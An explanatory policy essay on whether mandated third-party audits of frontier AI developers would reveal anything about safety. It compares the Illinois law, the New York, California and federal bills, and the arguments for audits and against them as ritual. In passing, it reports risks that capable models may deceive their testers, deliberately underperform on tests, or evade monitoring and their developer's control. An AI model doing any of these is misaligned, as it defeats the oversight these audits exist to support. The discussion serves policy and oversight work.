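# Mandated third-party reports on AI developers: would they reveal anything about safety?

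## What a third-party responsibility report is, and when one is informative

A third-party responsibility report is a periodic report on a company's conduct or risks, written or checked by an outside organisation. The most familiar early example is the audit of a company's accounts. Similar reports now exist for pollution, working conditions and food hygiene, and governments have begun to extend the practice to artificial intelligence (AI). In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, which US state laws define as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

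Readers learn nothing new about danger from an audit, even a competent and honest one, if a dangerous developer would have received the same result as a safe one.

### Four kinds of report

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, found that people use "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, often for work with quite different aims. At least four different things are called reports.

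One kind of report is the company's own disclosure, for which the company gathers the facts, decides which to publish and writes them up. Sustainability reports start out this way, and so do the documents that AI developers publish with a new model. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must publish a summary of its own risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators by the time it releases the model. After a run of hacking failures involving OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) pointed to the weakness of self-disclosure, because the public knew of the failures only because the companies chose to reveal them. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent oversight of AI. The victim of a break-in can sometimes raise the alarm without the culprit's help, but no outside body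 was responsible for looking for these failures.

In an audit, a qualified outsider examines a company's activities, records and technology, then gives assurance that the company's statements are accurate or that it meets some standard. This is roughly the definition in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from 48 authors, several of whom work for organisations that assess AI models. The auditor sees material that the public does not. Audits vary in depth, from a light check, which accountants call limited assurance, to a more thorough one, called reasonable assurance.

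A rating is a score or grade that an outsider gives to many companies on one scale, often uninvited. One example is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit. Ratings make companies easy to compare, but a rater who relies on public information has to decide how to score what a company hasn't disclosed. Buck Shlegeris, in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, recalls that the scorecard AI Lab Watch marked Google down on security because Google had disclosed little about it, and that some people at Google DeepMind then thought the scorecard less credible. If the rater had guessed at undisclosed security instead, a developer with poor security would have scored better by disclosing nothing.

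In a direct test, somebody runs the product and records what it does, rather than reviewing paperwork. METR, a non-profit evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute test models for dangerous capabilities in this way. According to Brundage and colleagues, the British institute and its US counterpart found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. But a model test is a narrow basis for judging a company, because thieves may steal the model, or the company may be using a riskier one internally that no outsider has tested.

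Real projects mix these kinds. METR tests models and has also reviewed a report that Anthropic wrote about the risk of sabotage by its own models. Buck Shlegeris calls the first activity fact generation and the second evidence analysis, and complains that well-known papers on AI auditing, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, conflate the two. Shlegeris expects outsiders to generate only a small share of the relevant facts and developers to supply the rest. If that is right, an outside reviewer will mostly analyze evidence the company chose, and will miss whatever the company left out unless the reviewer knows to ask for it.

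Readers also have to trust the reviewer's judgement, as well as the reviewer's honesty, when the reviewer publishes a conclusion but keeps the supporting facts private. Brundage and colleagues accept this limitation because many details of AI security are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

### The ESG precedent

The largest existing body of responsibility reporting is ESG, short for environmental, social and governance. Companies write the reports themselves, including almost all of the world's 250 largest, according to KPMG's *survey of sustainability reporting 2024* (2024). GRI (2026), which publishes the most widely used reporting standard, drew on reports from almost 15,000 listed companies in 132 jurisdictions for its latest study. Separate firms then rate the companies; *ESG Integration into Corporate Strategy Value Realization* (2025) lists MSCI, S&P Global,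 Moody's and FTSE Russell among the main ones. The most important readers are institutional investors, who use the information to allocate money and oversee the companies they own, as *Optimal incentive scheme for ESG disclosure* (2026) describes. According to *Measuring ESG Risk in Supply Networks* (2026), the scores tend not to be freely available, because raters sell them to investors, and the rating methods are not fully transparent. Companies work to raise their scores, which is what the designers of ESG wanted, provided that a better score means better conduct.

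*Human Rights and ESG Assessments* (2024), by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US federal agency, warns that goals and standards in both ESG and AI assessment may be too varied for meaningful results. It also says that when ESG assessors cannot answer a question, such as what happens deep in a supply chain, they judge the process instead, asking whether the company made its best efforts to find out. NTIA suggests that AI evaluators might do the same where outcomes can't be measured. Judging the process is a sensible fallback if companies with good procedures are safer, but not if any company can copy those procedures.

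### What auditors measure against

An auditor judges a company against a standard, called the criterion, and the choice of criterion largely determines what a clean result can mean. Brundage and colleagues name three for AI audits: the company's own stated policies, the regulations that apply to it, and industry best practice.

An auditor can check a developer against its own frontier AI framework, the document in which the developer states how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. If one developer promises a week of testing before each release, another promises three months and a commitment to hold back any model that fails, and both keep their promises, the auditor must pass both. Readers learn that both companies kept their word, which is useful to know, but not which of them promised enough. The developer that promised more is also more likely to fail such an audit,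 because it has more to live up to. A common external standard would remove that problem, if a good one existed. Brundage and colleagues themselves say that auditing depends on a meaningful set of standards and strong incentives to comply with them.

The subject of the audit matters as much as the standard. For AI developers the subject is mostly "catastrophic risk", which the Illinois General Assembly defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of the following:

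- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Illinois closely followed the definitions in the earlier California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Those definitions exclude a good deal of harm. For example, a chatbot that encouraged self-harm in many users, one at a time, would cause no single incident of the required size. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine that kind of harm too. So a report could be excellent evidence about catastrophic risk but no evidence about the rest of a developer's conduct, or the reverse.

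### When a report is informative

A report is informative if its findings would probably have been different had the company been more or less dangerous. A report can be accurate without meeting this standard. For example, "The company has a risk committee that meets monthly" may be true, but if reckless companies have risk committees too, it doesn't help readers distinguish them from careful ones.

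Doctors have a measure for this. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, a short guide in the *BMJ*, define the likelihood ratio of a test result as the probability of that result in people who have the disease divided by its probability in people who do not. Put a serious hidden fault in place of the disease and an audit in place of the test, and the rule becomes:

likelihood ratio = share of faulty developers that get the result ÷ share of sound developers that get it

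odds of a fault after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

A ratio above one raises the odds of a fault, a ratio below one lowers them, and a ratio of one leaves them unchanged.

Suppose that one developer in five has a serious hidden fault, so the odds of a fault are one to four, or 0.25. Suppose also that a lenient audit gives a clean report to 95% of sound developers and 85% of faulty ones. The likelihood ratio of a clean report is then 0.85 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.89. A clean report lowers the odds of a fault from 0.25 to about 0.22, and the chance from 20% to about 18%, so it is barely informative.

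Now suppose a sharper audit, which 90% of sound developers pass but only 30% of faulty ones. The ratio for a clean report drops to one third, and the chance of a fault after it is about 8%. An adverse report has a ratio of 0.70 ÷ 0.10, or 7, and raises the chance to about 64%. The same sums in whole companies, for 100 developers of which 20 are faulty:

| | Lenient audit | Sharper audit |
|---|---|---|
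| Sound developers with a clean report | 76 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Faulty developers with a clean report | 17 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Chance of a fault after a clean report | 18% | 8% |
| Developers with an adverse report | 7 | 22 |
| Chance of a fault after an adverse report | 43% | 64% |

An adverse report from a lenient audit can be informative even when a pass means very little. Here, an adverse report raises the chance of a fault from 20% to about 43%, but only seven developers in 100 get one, and 17 of the 20 faulty developers are among the 93 that pass. The medical data in Deeks and Altman show the same asymmetry. Among patients with obstructive airway disease, 28.4% had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 40 years or more, against 1.4% of people without the disease. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 20, so such a history would raise a 10% probability of disease to about 70%.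 The absence of such a history has a ratio of 0.73 and would lower the same 10% probability only to about 7.5%.

Even the sharper audit falls short of the medical standard. Deeks and Altman treat ratios above 10 or below 0.1 as strong evidence in most circumstances. If 90% of sound developers still passed, a clean report would reach 0.1 only if no more than 9% of faulty ones passed, which is fewer than two of the 20 in the table. Deeks and Altman also warn that reducing a many-valued result to positive or negative can lose information. Likewise, an audit's list of failures, with the severity of each, may be far more informative than its overall verdict.

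These percentages are invented, and nobody can yet supply real ones for AI developers. The smoking figures came from 148 patients with the disease and 144 without it, whose diagnoses had been established independently. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and there is no independent way to tell which of them have serious hidden faults. Any estimate of how often a dangerous developer would pass has to rely on evidence from other industries, where researchers could eventually compare the reports with actual accidents, emissions or bank failures.

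### Sorting companies, changing them, and moving readers

An informative report distinguishes safe companies from unsafe ones. Whether the report changes what companies do and whether anyone acts on it are separate questions. People who argue about mandatory reporting often answer one of these three questions and assume they have answered them all.

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes how policymakers usually hope disclosure will work. A company discloses something, users notice and change their choices, and the company notices this and changes its conduct. One success was in Los Angeles County, where restaurants have had to post an A, B or C in the window since 1997, based on an inspector's 100-point checklist. Early research by Jin and Leslie found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, that hygiene improved,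 and that hospital admissions for food-related illness dropped. Fung and colleagues concluded that state schemes for reporting medical errors had failed, although grades for hospitals would seem more urgent, since some US hospitals were ten times safer than others. It took expert judgement to tell an error from an unavoidable bad outcome, staff could easily miss or hide errors, and most patients ignored the report cards and asked their doctor or family instead.

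Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), in *Disclosure*, reviewed the research and found that disclosure often barely affects the people who receive it but significantly affects those who provide it, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. For example, a US rule that employers must inform workers about hazardous chemicals appears to have influenced employers' decisions more than workers'. AI audits could have a similar effect. If every developer fixed its faults because it expected an audit, all of them would pass. The audits would have done a great deal of good, even though the reports wouldn't distinguish one developer from another. But useless auditors would also pass everyone, so a long run of clean reports wouldn't show whether the audits had worked.

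Companies can also change their conduct without improving it. US manufacturers cut their total toxic releases after they had to disclose them, but Fung and colleagues note that some may have switched to unlisted and perhaps more toxic chemicals, and that others changed only their estimating methods or definitions. Readers can also make mistakes by acting on a report that does not sort companies properly. Investors looking for companies that are ready for a low-carbon economy move money based on ESG scores, but according to *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), they cannot reliably use those scores to tell firms that are cutting emissions from firms that have become good at disclosure.

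People will act on a report only if it reaches them where they already make decisions. Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006), in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, call such information "embedded" in everyday routines, and think that embedding it in the routines of both companies and readers is the most important condition for success. Diners, for example, see a restaurant's grade at the door. Few chatbot users will ever open the developer's audit report, so the readers who matter are more likely to be regulators, insurers and large customers. Brundage and colleagues would therefore build audits into government purchasing, with especially strong requirements for AI systems in defence and health.

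## What the new laws and bills ask auditors of AI developers to report

Two months after Illinois enacted its audit requirement, California passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. A New York state senator and a member of Congress have introduced bills that would require developers to do so.

These laws and bills share much of their wording. They differ mainly in whether the auditor may judge the developer's safety rules or only whether the developer follows them, and in whether anyone outside the company sees the auditor's report before the company edits it.

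### The Illinois audit

The Illinois duty applies to large frontier developers, meaning those that have trained a model above the computing threshold and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Illinois General Assembly barred either party from having a financial interest in the other, and the developer from tying payment to the audit's results. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models. But Illinois does not license or register auditors, so the developer initially decides who is competent.

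The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. But the developer may forbid the auditor to take notes, make copies or remove documents, and may require the auditor to read them on its premises. Under those rules, an auditor could still notice that the developer had skipped a test, but would find it harder to compare hundreds of documents or to prove the omission later. The clause covers only materials, and gives the auditor no express right to interview staff or run tests on a model.

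The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the part of the Act that covers frameworks and transparency;
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them real authority;
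- the audit's methods and the nature of the information reviewed;
- the names of the audit team, any conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them, and the lead auditor's signature.

The legislature set no deadline for finishing the report, so the first ones may not appear until late 2028 or even after that.

### How much of the standard the developer writes

The auditor judges compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which requires the developer to write, publish and obey a frontier AI framework covering ten topics. These include how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such a model, how it secures unreleased models against theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must describe its approach to each topic, but the legislature left nearly all of the content up to the developer.

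That includes the danger thresholds. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards only once a model can guide a complete novice through making a biological weapon. The developer can then release without extra safeguards a model that gets a trained biologist past the hardest step, and still pass the audit.

The developer can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. National and international standards apply only indirectly, through a requirement that the developer describe how it approaches incorporating them.

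However, some of Section 10 doesn't depend on the developer's own choices. Besides publishing risk summaries with each new model, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. It may redact published documents only where necessary for certain listed purposes. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk or whether it follows its framework, although statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. An auditor checking compliance with the whole section would therefore compare the company's public claims with its internal records. A less thorough audit might check only the ten topics, and the Act doesn't clearly rule that out.

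The assessment of internal controls also depends less on what the developer promised. Even if a developer has kept every commitment, the auditor can report that its safety staff have no power to delay a release. That could help readers tell a careful developer from a careless one, but the Act sets no standard for good controls, so two auditors might describe the same company quite differently.

The stated scope of the audit does not cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which are in other sections of the Act. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the Act's obligations. The legislature may have intended this broader scope, because a later clause about which federal rules could replace the Illinois ones refers to audits of incident reporting. But as the audit clause is worded, an auditor need not check whether a developer reported an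 incident to the state within the required 72 hours.

Illinois also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts only if it leads to death, injury or mass harm that the Act calls catastrophic. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without hurting anyone, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

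### Who sees the Illinois report

The auditor delivers the report to the developer, which must publish a high-level summary and a copy within 30 days. The developer may first redact the copy as necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that material.

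The developer also sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. If either asks for access to the report, the Illinois Act allows the developer to provide it "with redactions". The Act exempts any unredacted copy that officials hold from public-records requests, so its drafters foresaw that officials might obtain one, perhaps through a lawsuit. But the audit clause doesn't require the developer to hand one over.

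An official who suspects that a paragraph redacted from an audit report describes a serious failure has little to go on except the developer's own explanation for the redaction. The developer may have bound the auditor who wrote the paragraph to confidentiality. The outsider best placed to check is the next year's auditor, which may well be the same firm, because it has a right to unredacted versions of everything published under the Act, including the previous audit report.

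Only the Attorney General can sue under the Act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, with revenue just above $500 million, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer can be penalized for failing to have an audit, publishing a misleading statement or breaking its own framework. An auditor's finding that the developer broke its framework gives the Attorney General a case to investigate, though a bad report is not itself a violation.

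### New York's bill: checking what the developer tells the public

New York already requires large developers to publish a framework. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would add a yearly review by an outside "third-party verifier." Senator Gounardes introduced the bill that May, and it went to committee. As in Illinois, the developer would hire and pay the verifier but could not make payment depend on the result.

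The verifier would report whether the developer had followed its framework and list any failures. It would also say where the framework needs more clarity or detail before anyone can properly judge compliance. This would help with a weakness of auditing a company against its own policy, since vague promises are hard to break. If a framework promised "appropriate" testing, a New York verifier could report that the word was too vague to check. The verifier would not have to say whether a clear promise was strict enough.

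The New York verifier would also check whether the developer's redactions were lawful, and whether anything the developer had told the public or the government about catastrophic risk was inconsistent with the verifier's findings. An Illinois auditor could arguably do both under Section 10, but the New York verifier would have to address them explicitly. A developer should fail the second check if it told the public it had found no serious problems when its own records showed one, but it might pass if it never mentioned the problem, because it would have made no statement inconsistent with the findings.

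The verifier would publish the summary within 60 days of completing the report, so the developer would no longer decide how to describe its results. The developer would have to link to the summary from its website, and the summary could not reveal trade secrets or security details. The full report would stay out of public records, but the Attorney General and the state office that oversees the law could inspect an unredacted version on request. This access is a considerable advantage over the Illinois arrangement, at least for regulators who know to request it.

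Until 2029 the developer could choose any verifier with which it had no financial ties. After that it would have to choose one the state had accredited for its expertise and its handling of conflicts of interest. The office could withdraw accreditation, and could bar a verifier's employees from taking jobs at frontier developers for a time after they leave. It would also decide how much access developers must give, which Illinois defines only as what is "reasonably necessary". The penalties would match those in Illinois.

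### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), one sets up a system for approving organisations that assess AI, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors. California, like New York, already requires frontier developers to publish a framework.

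The first law, SB 813, passed the Assembly by a final vote of 67 to 6 and the Senate by 39 to none (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026). The law requires a state agency to write criteria, by the start of 2028, for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. They may take payment at market rates from the companies they assess, but the terms can't depend on the result, and the auditors must stay free of those companies' control. Each auditor will report to the state every year on its own methods, funding and governance, not on the safety of any developer.

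Under the law, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to engage one of these organisations, or undergo any audit, to build or operate an AI system in California. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme voluntary. Developers do have one reason to take part, because if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor had examined it under an approved standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. That may persuade some companies to pay for an audit, most likely those that expect to do well.

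The second law, AB 1405, restricts who may carry out audits. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must set up a register of auditors by 1 January 2029, and that from that date unregistered people may not carry out "covered" audits. Both laws define these as assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, so even a voluntary covered audit would be about compliance. OpenAI supported both measures, while a software trade association opposed them because they would create a separate Californian regime.

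In December 2026, California legislators proposed the Assure Act, which is much more intrusive. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reported that the act would put outside auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development. State officials could also halt a model's training in an emergency, according to *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Depending on the terms, an auditor inside the company might watch staff make safety decisions instead of reconstructing them from documents the staff wrote, as an annual auditor has to.

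### The federal bill: is the framework good enough?

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representative Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, provides for two separate reviews. The first is an annual compliance audit, worded much like the one in Illinois's law. It would apply to developers that have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The auditor would check whether the developer follows its own framework, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so the developer would have less freedom to write an easy one. The auditor would have access to the developer's staff, computer systems and documents.

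The second review would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, which the Illinois auditor doesn't have to do. The review would cover models in internal use as well as released ones.

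Adequate has a particular meaning here. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. One natural way to read this is as a comparison of expected values:

probability of benefits × size of benefits > probability of catastrophe × size of catastrophe

Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $50 billion of benefits, after allowing for the chance that they never arrive, and estimates that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the verifier puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the safeguards pass. A colleague who puts it at 10% gets an expected loss of $100 billion and fails them. Nobody has the data to show which verifier is right. The test also allows more danger where the benefits are larger. If the expected benefits were $200 billion, both verifiers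 would pass the safeguards, even though the model was no safer. Readers of a favourable report would need to see the verifier's estimates to know how to interpret the pass.

To get a licence, a verifier would have to submit its proposed benchmarks and methods to the Under Secretary, who would grant the licence only if they were adequate. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and the developer had failed to make the recommended repairs. The risk of losing its licence would give a verifier a reason to look for faults, but its legal liability would be slight, because victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

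The licensed verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit the findings before the government saw them. Each report would have to disclose any material limit on the verifier's access. The developer would then have 14 days to say what it was doing about the recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether that was enough. If the verifier concluded that new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, it would have to report again within seven days. For an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development or use.

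The U.S. House of Representatives bill would also let the Under Secretary check the verifiers' work by ordering a new assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an earlier one. The public would still depend on a redacted copy that the developer published, but officials could challenge redactions they thought too broad.

The bill is less clearly drafted on the ordinary compliance audit. One clause requires the developer to send the Under Secretary a redacted report, while another requires it to send an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. Read together, the clauses would give the Under Secretary both versions.

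| | Illinois law | New York bill | California's two laws | Federal bill: compliance audit | Federal bill: licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed July 2026; audits from 2028 | Introduced May 2026 | Signed September 2026 | Introduced July 2026 | Introduced July 2026 |
| Who picks the auditor | Developer | Developer; from 2029, only accredited verifiers | Developer, if it wants an audit; from 2029, only registered auditors | Developer | Developer, from licensed verifiers |
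| Who pays | Developer; pay not tied to results | Developer; pay not tied to results | Assessed company may pay, at market rates | Developer; pay not tied to results | Developer, under conflict-of-interest rules still to be written |
| Criterion | Section 10 of the Act, including the developer's own framework | Developer's own framework; also its redactions and public statements | Controls needed to comply with state law | Developer's own framework, subject to federal minimum requirements | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk |
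| Access | Necessary materials, under the developer's security rules | Necessary materials; state sets the level | No terms in SB 813 | Necessary materials, staff and systems, under the developer's security rules | Necessary materials, staff and systems; verifier must report limits |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | No requirement | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Who publishes | Developer: summary and redacted report | Verifier: summary only | No duty to publish in SB 813 | Developer: summary and redacted report | Developer: summary and redacted report |
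| Maximum penalty for the developer | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | None for going without an audit | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

Because the federal bill's penalties accrue daily, a developer that went 30 days without a required audit could owe up to $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

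Congress could also end the Illinois audits. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the federal bill would stop states from imposing their own new duties on auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier AI, and gives the Illinois Act as an example of the laws the bill targets. The largest developers would then face a tougher review than Illinois requires. But the compliance audits would start up to a year after the bill became law, and the licensed verifiers could start only after the Under Secretary had written the rules and approved at least one verifier. If Congress passed the bill as written shortly before 2028, the first Illinois reports might never appear, and readers could wait well into 2029 for an outside judgement on whether any framework was adequate.

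## Three views on whether the reports will reveal anything

The Illinois audit bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 (Schweikert 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*) and the House 110 to 0 (Daily Herald). OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Three technology lobbying groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, objecting most to the audit.

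The first audits may come well before 2028. Stan reported on 6 December 2026 that leading AI companies had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

Some people think the reports will show outsiders how safe a developer is, while others expect paperwork and false comfort. A third group cares less about what the public learns than about the effects of audits inside companies, in court and on a new profession. Some of its members would rather have the government test models itself. Several people and companies hold more than one of these views.

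### The decisive facts are inside the company

Brundage and colleagues argue that public information already leaves out what a reader would need to judge a developer's claims, such as the exact conditions of a test and whether anyone softened or withheld bad results. They expect this gap to widen, for four reasons:

- A developer may use its most dangerous models only internally, where no outsider can try them.
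- It may publish less about its safeguards, because criminals could use the details to get around them.
- As systems come to combine several interacting models, the final answer reveals less about how the system reached it.
- More capable models may deceive the people testing them, or do badly in tests on purpose.

The next premise is that a company's own statements can't fill the gap, even if the company is honest. Members of a close team tend to stop voicing doubts. Managers may press safety staff to narrow their work, or to sign off early so a launch can go ahead. An outsider has no launch date to meet, and one who has examined several developers may notice when a company lacks a safeguard that is common elsewhere.

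The last premise is that an outsider can see the secrets, keep them, and still publish a conclusion that others can rely on. Companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers, and penetration testers hired to try to break into their systems. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts that AI auditors will act like accounting firms.

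Brundage and colleagues also argue that buyers can't tell careful developers from careless ones, so careless developers can make the same claims while spending less on safety work. A credible audit would let careful developers prove the difference, but only if careless developers find the audit harder to pass.

The audits in this proposal go well beyond what Illinois requires. Auditors would interview staff, examine how the company trains its models, and choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. The auditors' conclusions would lapse once the systems changed. Brundage and colleagues warn that without high standards auditing could become a checkbox exercise, so a reader could accept all their premises and still expect little from the first Illinois reports.

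The politicians behind the law have claimed less. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored it in the Senate, said in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats that it would put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". According to Schweikert, she said the audits were meant to ensure compliance, which an audit could do without showing how dangerous a model is. In the debate over an early draft of the federal bill, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action argued that going without independent verifiers was riskier than relying on them, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

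Developers have been more enthusiastic. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for yearly audits of a developer's framework, internal controls and governance, under the same standards in all jurisdictions. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, praised Illinois in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* for requiring independent verification of key disclosures. That September, Lehane also endorsed the audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have an independent evaluator publish a review of each developer's tests and risk reports, so readers would hear from the evaluator directly.

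Developers' support is weak evidence about whether the reports would be informative. A careful developer would welcome audits that proved it was careful, but a careless one might welcome them too if it expected everyone to pass and wanted a single federal law to replace the state ones. OpenAI has asked Congress for such a law.

### Auditing as ritual

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made the best-known case for pessimism in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). He was writing mainly about Britain, where auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services.

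Power argues that what people care about, such as whether a hospital treats patients well, is usually expensive or impossible for an auditor to observe, so the auditor checks the organisation's own system for controlling quality. To pass, the organisation has to become auditable by producing procedures, targets and signatures that an outsider can inspect. Those can be in order even if the care is bad. Sometimes the paperwork has little effect on the real work. In other cases, staff start to favour work that leaves a record. Because the effects of an audit are also hard to observe, a scandal seldom discredits auditing itself. People decide that the auditors did it badly and ask for more auditing.

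Suppose an AI developer's framework requires a senior manager to read the risk assessment and approve each release. The auditor finds twelve releases and twelve signed approvals. These records would look the same whether the manager had questioned the testers for a week each time or signed without reading a page.

A lenient audit can leave readers worse informed than no audit. In the invented figures used earlier, the chance of a serious hidden fault was 20% before any audit, 18% after a clean report from a lenient audit and 8% after a clean report from a sharper one. A reader who mistakes the lenient audit for the sharper one would put the chance at 8% when it is 18%, a bigger error than staying at 20%. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu called this kind of problem "audit washing" in a 2022 paper for the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, and warned that a badly designed audit can draw attention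 away from harms or even excuse them.

Industry groups reached a similar conclusion from the wording of the Illinois bill. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) testified for NetChoice that the bill told auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but nobody had written any for the safety of frontier models, and no recognised body certified auditors for this work. Bos also objected that the bill left its central terms undefined. He asked whether a 0.1% chance of catastrophe would count as reasonable, or 0.01%, and whether "meaningful" human oversight meant reviewing every decision a model makes or every tenth one. He argued that the audit "becomes theater" because an auditor can't judge whether a company has followed a rule whose meaning is unsettled.

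A week later Bos asked Governor Pritzker to veto the bill, or at least strike the audit clause. CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) warned of "process for process's sake" and of auditors who would reach inconsistent results. CCIA wanted Illinois to copy Virginia, where legislators had first ordered a study of whether objective measures of AI risk exist and whether a state agency could license and oversee auditors.

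Some legislators had the same worry. John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, said in committee that nothing in the bill would stop a next-door neighbour from acting as auditor. Schweikert reports that the sponsors then amended the bill to say who may carry out an audit. The lobby group TechNet still complained that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations".

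These groups want fewer obligations for technology companies, and they also argued that the audits would be expensive. An audit can be both expensive and uninformative, so the two objections are compatible. But Bos goes too far in suggesting that auditors can do nothing useful until every term is defined. If a developer has promised to test whether each model helps with biological weapons before releasing it, an auditor can check whether it ran the tests without deciding how much risk is reasonable.

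*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, gives much the same answer. It argues that the Illinois audit is feasible because it is modest and does not assess whether the safeguards are adequate, a question on which experts still disagree. But this defence concedes a good deal, because a modest audit also settles less about danger. The paper also admits that several developers make promises too vague to audit, and quotes one that says it "may also solicit external expert input".

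The NYU center also thinks that auditors have enough time to prepare, because the audit duty starts about 18 months after the law's signing. The history of a federal reporting rule suggests otherwise. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology on OpenAI's proposal, notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

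The White House agreement allows far less time. According to Stan, the companies set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, so they will have appointed their auditors before the control standards are due. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a "giant loophole" in the agreement, under a standfirst about who audits the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would presumably gain from stricter rules about who may do the work. If all six companies find auditors by the deadline, that will disprove the claim that no auditors are available, but it won't show that the auditors are competent.

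### What audits might do besides inform the public

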